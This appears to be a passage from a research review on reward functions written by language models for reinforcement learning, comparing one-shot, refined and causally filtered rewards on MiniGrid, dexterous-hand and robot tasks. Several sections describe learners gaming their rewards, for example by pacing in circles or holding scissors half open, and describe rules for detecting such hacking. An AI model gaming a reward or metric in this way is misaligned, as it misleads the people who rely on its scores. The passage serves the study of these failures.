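Every method succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on two more grid tasks. The one-shot rewards made no significant difference on the running and hopping tasks.

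One-shot rewards helped a great deal on the larger DoorKey grid, but they cut success from 64.4 to 38.2 per cent on LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava on its way to the goal. They lowered success on three grid tasks in all, the three where the learner did best without shaping and so had the most room to get worse. Hand-written shaping also lowered success on FourRooms.

On DoorKey-8×8, the one-shot success rates had a standard deviation of 47 points, so most programs worked either nearly always or hardly ever. To find out whether this was due to the program or to luck in training, Wang and colleagues trained policies on five programs, using the same five seeds for each. The choice of program accounted for an estimated 96 per cent of the variance on DoorKey-8×8, with a confidence interval from 66 to 100. When a reward fails on this task, a new program is therefore more likely to help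 than another seed. On KeyCorridor the estimate was 50 per cent, but the interval ran from 0 to 90, which is too wide to show how much the program mattered.

### Paying for the wrong thing

The agent that walked in circles was scoring well under its generated reward. Suppose it moves forward on four steps out of five and turns on the fifth. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 0.02 per forward step then gives a discounted return of about 1.6, while stepping into a goal worth 1 ends the episode with a return of 1.02. Wang and colleagues call this fault reward flooding. Another of their programs gave a reward of 0.01 for every step on which the agent held the key.

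*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which two simulated hands had to open a pair of scissors. The reward included a term for how far open the scissors were. The hands held them slightly open and kept collecting reward without completing the task.

It isn't clear that the reward was at fault here. Suppose slightly open scissors earn 0.2 per step and fully open ones earn 1. If the episode continues after success, opening them fully is the best policy, and the learner got stuck before finding it. If success ends the episode, holding them slightly open for 100 steps earns 20 without discounting, which is more than opening them fully earns, so the reward is at fault. The published curves show high reward with low success, which fits both explanations. Scoring a recorded success with the same reward would have shown which one is right.

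Human experts also write rewards like this. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 reinforcement learning practitioners to train the best agent they could in a version of the food-and-water world, choosing the reward, the algorithm and its settings. Of these, 53 per cent wrote rewards whose optimal policy did not do the task. They tended to judge how good each state and action was, whereas the learner adds up the rewards over time.

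For example, an expert might give 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.5 for being both hungry and thirsty. These rewards rank the three states sensibly, but the best policy under them may be never to eat. Suppose a drink lasts ten steps and the food is five steps from the water. A round trip then consists of five steps at 0.5, five steps of eating at 1 and five steps back at −0.5, which averages 0.33 per step, while staying at the water and drinking earns 0.5 per step. The reward for moving forward looks like the same mistake, since a step forward is often better than standing still, but a thousand steps forward are not better than arriving.

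### Rewards with nothing to learn from

In another of Yang and colleagues' examples, two hands had to grasp a pot and lift it. The language model rewarded the pot's upward speed, and both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero throughout training. Yang and colleagues explain that the speed changes too quickly and erratically during contact to guide the learner.

If the term counts downward speed as negative, the speeds over an episode add up to the height gained, so the term is close to potential-based shaping with height as the potential. It would then leave the goal almost unchanged, so it does not obviously reward the wrong thing. But it would still be useless to a learner whose hands never grip the pot.

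Yang and colleagues also estimated how common such failures are. They classed a reward as giving no usable learning signal if the return and the success rate both stayed near zero, and as gamed if the return was high while the agent failed. Over 20 two-handed tasks, they report that 21.2 per cent of Eureka's rewards gave no usable signal and that learners gamed another 10.4 per cent. The figures for URDP, which adds Bayesian tuning of the weights, were 12.6 and 4.7 per cent.

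Such measurements are rare, since most papers give only a single anecdote, but these are hard to interpret. The paper gives no numerical thresholds for "near zero" or "high" and does not state how many rewards it classified. Success near zero may also have causes other than the reward. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, even the hand-written reward succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time, and they too found it hard to distinguish weak shaping from a learner that had failed for other reasons.

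Yang and colleagues are also promoting their own alternative to Eureka, and they give no failure rate for it. URDP, which comes out better than Eureka, seems to be earlier work by some of the same people, since its authors include a Y. Yang and an M. Xin.

Taken at face value, the rates mean that nearly a third of Eureka's programs failed. A search can tolerate this because both kinds of failure lead to a low F, so it rejects the program and wastes only the training run. One-shot generation does not filter out failures this way.

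### Code that misreads the environment

In MiniGrid, action 0 turns the agent left, action 1 turns it right and action 2 moves it forward. Some of the programs that Wang and colleagues examined treated these numbers as directions of movement. A program that treats action 0 as a move to the left may reward the agent for turning on the spot. Other programs used undocumented data fields. If a field is missing and the code falls back on a default value, the program will not crash, but the agent may never receive the bonus that depends on that field.

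To fix this, they tested a fuller prompt that listed all seven actions, the meaning of the observations and every available field. With this prompt, none of the accepted programs from three language models used an undocumented field or an invalid action number. However, a check for invalid numbers can't detect a valid number used with the wrong meaning. The audit of the earlier programs was also qualitative, so there is no earlier error rate to compare this result with.

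Running the code in a sandbox was still useful. The validator rejected 29 drafts from DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the three models, mostly because it could not extract a function from the response or the code tried to import modules. These errors required another call to the language model but no training time.

### Revising a reward after a trial run

Wang and colleagues treat a bad reward as a program to debug. Their refinement method for grid worlds works as follows:

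1. Train a policy on the current reward for 500 episodes.
2. Stop revising if it succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time.
3. If the average shaped return is above 0.5 and the success rate below 20 per cent, warn of possible reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, warn that the shaping may be too weak.
4. Show the language model its code, the results, any warnings and a standing list of common mistakes, and ask for a new version.

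After at most three revisions, a new policy trains from scratch on the final reward for 3,000 episodes.

In one run on DoorKey-8×8, the first program rewarded the agent for holding the key, and the agent succeeded 29 per cent of the time in the trial. The next version dropped that reward and instead rewarded progress across the grid, which raised success to 67 per cent. A third version, with larger bonuses for milestones, reached 78 per cent. The final version removed the continuing bonuses for exploration and penalised the agent for standing still. After full training with this version, the agent succeeded 99 per cent of the time.

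Extra training does not explain the gains. When the unshaped learner trained for the same total of 4,500 episodes, it reached only 4.7 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9 per cent on KeyCorridor.

A second attempt alone explains little of the improvement on KeyCorridor. When the language model was given only the numerical results and a request to improve the reward, success was 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor and 68.6 per cent on DoorKey-8×8. Adding the fixed list of mistakes, without a diagnosis of the specific program, raised these figures to 70.7 and 87.6 per cent. The full method, which includes the diagnosis, reached 86.7 and 97.6 per cent, but neither gain over the list alone was statistically significant. On DoorKey-8×8, a single seed that scored 1 per cent without the diagnosis and 100 per cent with it accounts for 9.9 of the 10 points gained. General advice, such as not to give a reward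 at every step, recovered much of the benefit, and the value of the automatic diagnosis remains uncertain.

The diagnosis can also be wrong. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door, and the agent has learned to do both but has not yet found the goal. Its shaped return is 1 and its success rate is zero, so the rule would wrongly indicate hacking when the agent has learned most of the task.

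Wang and colleagues suspect that this happened on KeyCorridor, where removing the hacking warning raised success from 71 to 100 per cent over three seeds. But three seeds are weak evidence. In the same test, success seemed to fall from 71 to 18 per cent when they removed a warning about plateaus, even though that warning requires more than 1,000 trial episodes and so could never appear in these runs.

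The evidence of false alarms is much clearer for running and hopping. Those tasks have no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero, even when the average return was around 2,000. The rule therefore flagged hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing terms that had been helping. A new rule based on falling or flat returns stopped these false alarms but did not produce a clear improvement. On Hopper, plain PPO with the extra training time reached a return of 882, compared with 472 for the corrected method.

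### The same instructions for both sides

The main comparison was also biased towards refinement, because only the refined rewards benefited from the standing list. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with three language models. One-shot and refined rewards used the same full description of the environment and the same general advice, and each pair started from the same first program. The table gives success rates in per cent over ten seeds.

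| Language model | DoorKey-8×8, one-shot | DoorKey-8×8, refined | KeyCorridor, one-shot | KeyCorridor, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.2 | 94.6 | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 99.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.5 | 99.6 | 62.7 | 77.9 |

Refinement had the higher average in five of the six comparisons, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, the test could not have found a significant difference because refinement changed the result for only four seeds. All four improved, but the smallest p-value this test can give with four changes is 0.125. These results don't rule out a real benefit, especially for programs that start badly. They also suggest that better initial instructions can replace some of the later debugging.

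The original result of 86.7 per cent on KeyCorridor now looks lucky. Haiku's refined rewards reached only 46.5 per cent in the stricter test, and smaller reruns of the original method gave between 35 and 71 per cent.

Choosing among several programs did about as well as refining one. With the same training budget as refinement, the best of three independent programs scored 92.3 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1 per cent on KeyCorridor. In the stricter setting, a small search that generated two programs, revised the better one twice and kept the best result averaged 98.4 and 61.7 per cent. It made four calls to the language model, the most that refinement could make. Neither method differed significantly from refinement. When a reward encourages the wrong behaviour or gives too little guidance, testing a few candidates therefore seems to work as well as diagnosing one, at least under PPO, the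 only learner in these experiments.

### Removing terms with a causal graph

Yang and colleagues try to prevent bad terms from entering the reward at all. They argue that a language model picks terms that sound related to the task, when it should pick terms that actually affect success. Their method has an expensive preparatory stage:

1. Use Eureka and URDP to produce about 140 rewards for 14 tasks.
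2. Train policies with 30 different sets of weights for each reward, or 4,200 runs in all, and record F.
3. Use a model trained for causal discovery to estimate which terms affect F, then correct the estimate with step-by-step records from the runs.
4. For a new task, give the language model the resulting graph and tell it to set the weight of every term with no path to F to zero.

Unlike MLREF, which uses correlations during training, this approach changes the weights deliberately. In one published sample, raising the weight of a grasping term from 0.15 to 0.5, with the other weights fixed, increased F from 0.19 to 0.42.

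On six tasks not used in preparation, the method wrote 16 programs per task without revising them and averaged a success rate of 0.85. This was similar to what URDP achieved after one to four rounds of revision. When the language model guessed the causal graph from the task description rather than from data, the average fell to 0.09. So the benefit came from the data, and telling a model to remove irrelevant terms can do harm if it has to guess which terms are irrelevant.

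Compared with a standard Eureka search of 80 candidates, the method saves 64 training runs per task, so it would need about 66 new tasks to make up for the 4,200 preparatory runs. It would need only 12 or 13 to make up for the elapsed time, because the preparatory runs can proceed in large parallel batches. They took about 50 hours, while each of Eureka's four rounds of revision takes about one hour. Neither calculation counts the searches that produced the first 140 rewards.

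The scissors example shows a limit of removing reward terms. How far the scissors are open is relevant to opening them, and the problem may be that the term rewards the same position again at every step. A potential-based term would reward opening them further and penalize closing them, which keeps the information without giving a lasting advantage to holding them half open. The paper does not compare this simpler fix with its own.

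As evidence that the remedy prevents gaming, Yang and colleagues show training curves for nine tasks in which reward and success rise together after they removed the suspect terms. They also recorded people operating a real robot on three tasks, with 25 successes and 25 failures for each. On average, the new rewards ranked the success above the failure in 96.5 per cent of pairs, compared with 53.9 per cent for rewards written without the graph. But this test used the average reward per step, so, like CARD's test, it would not detect a constant reward for wandering. They did not use a policy trained on these rewards to control the robot.

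### Rewards that suit only one learner

Whether a reward encourages the wrong behavior or gives too little guidance can depend on the learner. In the three-step corridor, a bonus of 0.1 per forward step is harmless at γ = 0.9 but makes endless pacing the best policy at γ = 0.99, so testing only at 0.9 would miss the problem.

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted to one learning set-up if it beats some other reward there but loses to it across a wider range of algorithms, settings and environments. They tested 5,196 rewards for the food-and-water world, scoring each by how often the agent was fed during training. They varied the discount factor and learning rate of Q-learning, and also tried three learners based on neural networks.

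Some rewards that did very well in one set-up did badly in another, and the rewards' rankings were largely uncorrelated between set-ups. Of the 30 experts, 68 per cent overfitted their reward to their chosen algorithm or settings. Such overfitting also affects research, because an algorithm used to tune a benchmark's reward has an advantage over any other algorithm trained on that reward.

An automated search also seems likely to overfit its rewards to one learner, because it tries many more rewards than a person would and usually scores them all with the same learner. Eureka's reward for turning an object may be an example, since it worked because PPO never found the policy that maximises it. The bilevel methods have a related problem, short-horizon bias, which favours rewards that suit the learner's next update.

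Nobody seems to have tested whether reward code overfits to the learning algorithm used in the search by searching with one algorithm and then ranking the same candidates with others. Eureka's published results can't show this because they used the same PPO settings for the search and the final training. Zheng, Oh and colleagues found some evidence against such overfitting when their lifetime reward carried over from policy-gradient to Q-learning agents, though only in a small grid world.

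The natural remedy is to score each candidate with several learners, which multiplies the amount of training. Many automated systems first settle on a reward and then tune everything else around it. Booth and colleagues suggest that tuning the reward and the other choices together may work better instead, though they do not test this.

### What the simulator's score leaves out

Moving from a simulator to a real robot is a severe change of environment, and it can also expose a bad reward. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used Eureka to write a reward for a small four-legged robot that had to walk forward at 2 metres per second. The resulting policy failed to walk on the real robot.

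The main problem here was F, which scored the simulated robot's performance. A policy can often raise such a score by overworking the motors or moving unnaturally. Including a penalty on motor force in the reward lowers the score, so a search that maximises F tends to favour rewards without the penalty. Adding the penalty afterwards is risky because, if it is too large, the robot learns to do little.

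Ma and colleagues instead told GPT-4 at the start to include terms for safe behaviour, such as smooth movement and stability, so that it could balance them against the rest of the reward. They also used domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction. The table shows results on a five-metre track.

| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Fixed | 0.00 | 0.00 |
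| With safety instructions | Fixed | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| With safety instructions | Varied, ranges set by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| With safety instructions | Varied, ranges set by GPT-4 after tests | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| With safety instructions | Varied, ranges set by GPT-4 without tests | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Human-designed | Varied, ranges set by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, so they are good evidence that the instructions turned an unusable policy into one that walked. But they compare only one final reward from each kind of search, and another Eureka search without the instructions might have found a reward that worked on the robot.

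The row without tests shows that a reward with safety terms is not enough to make a robot safe. In the successful version, the system first tested a trained policy in simulators with different values for each physical property and noted the range in which it still worked. GPT-4 then chose narrower ranges within those limits. With the same reward but without this information, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way on the real robot, and many immediately triggered the protection that cuts power to the motors.

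The safety instructions change what GPT-4 writes, but the system still picks the program with the highest F in simulation. If one candidate spares the motors and another scores slightly higher by straining them, the system picks the second. Penalizing motor effort in F would remove the incentive to strain the motors, but Ma and colleagues did not test this.

Remedies for an incomplete metric have so far depended on what the metric left out. A person's comments improved the gait of Eureka's humanoid, and RRI added new criteria to its rubrics to fix them. All these remedies require a person or another model to detect the omission.

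Ma and colleagues trained a robot hand to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. Policies trained with generated rewards turned it 4.67 radians on average, against 3.24 for the human-designed policy. But they dropped the cube after an average of 16 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. Which did better overall depends on how much dropping the cube matters, and people may disagree about that.
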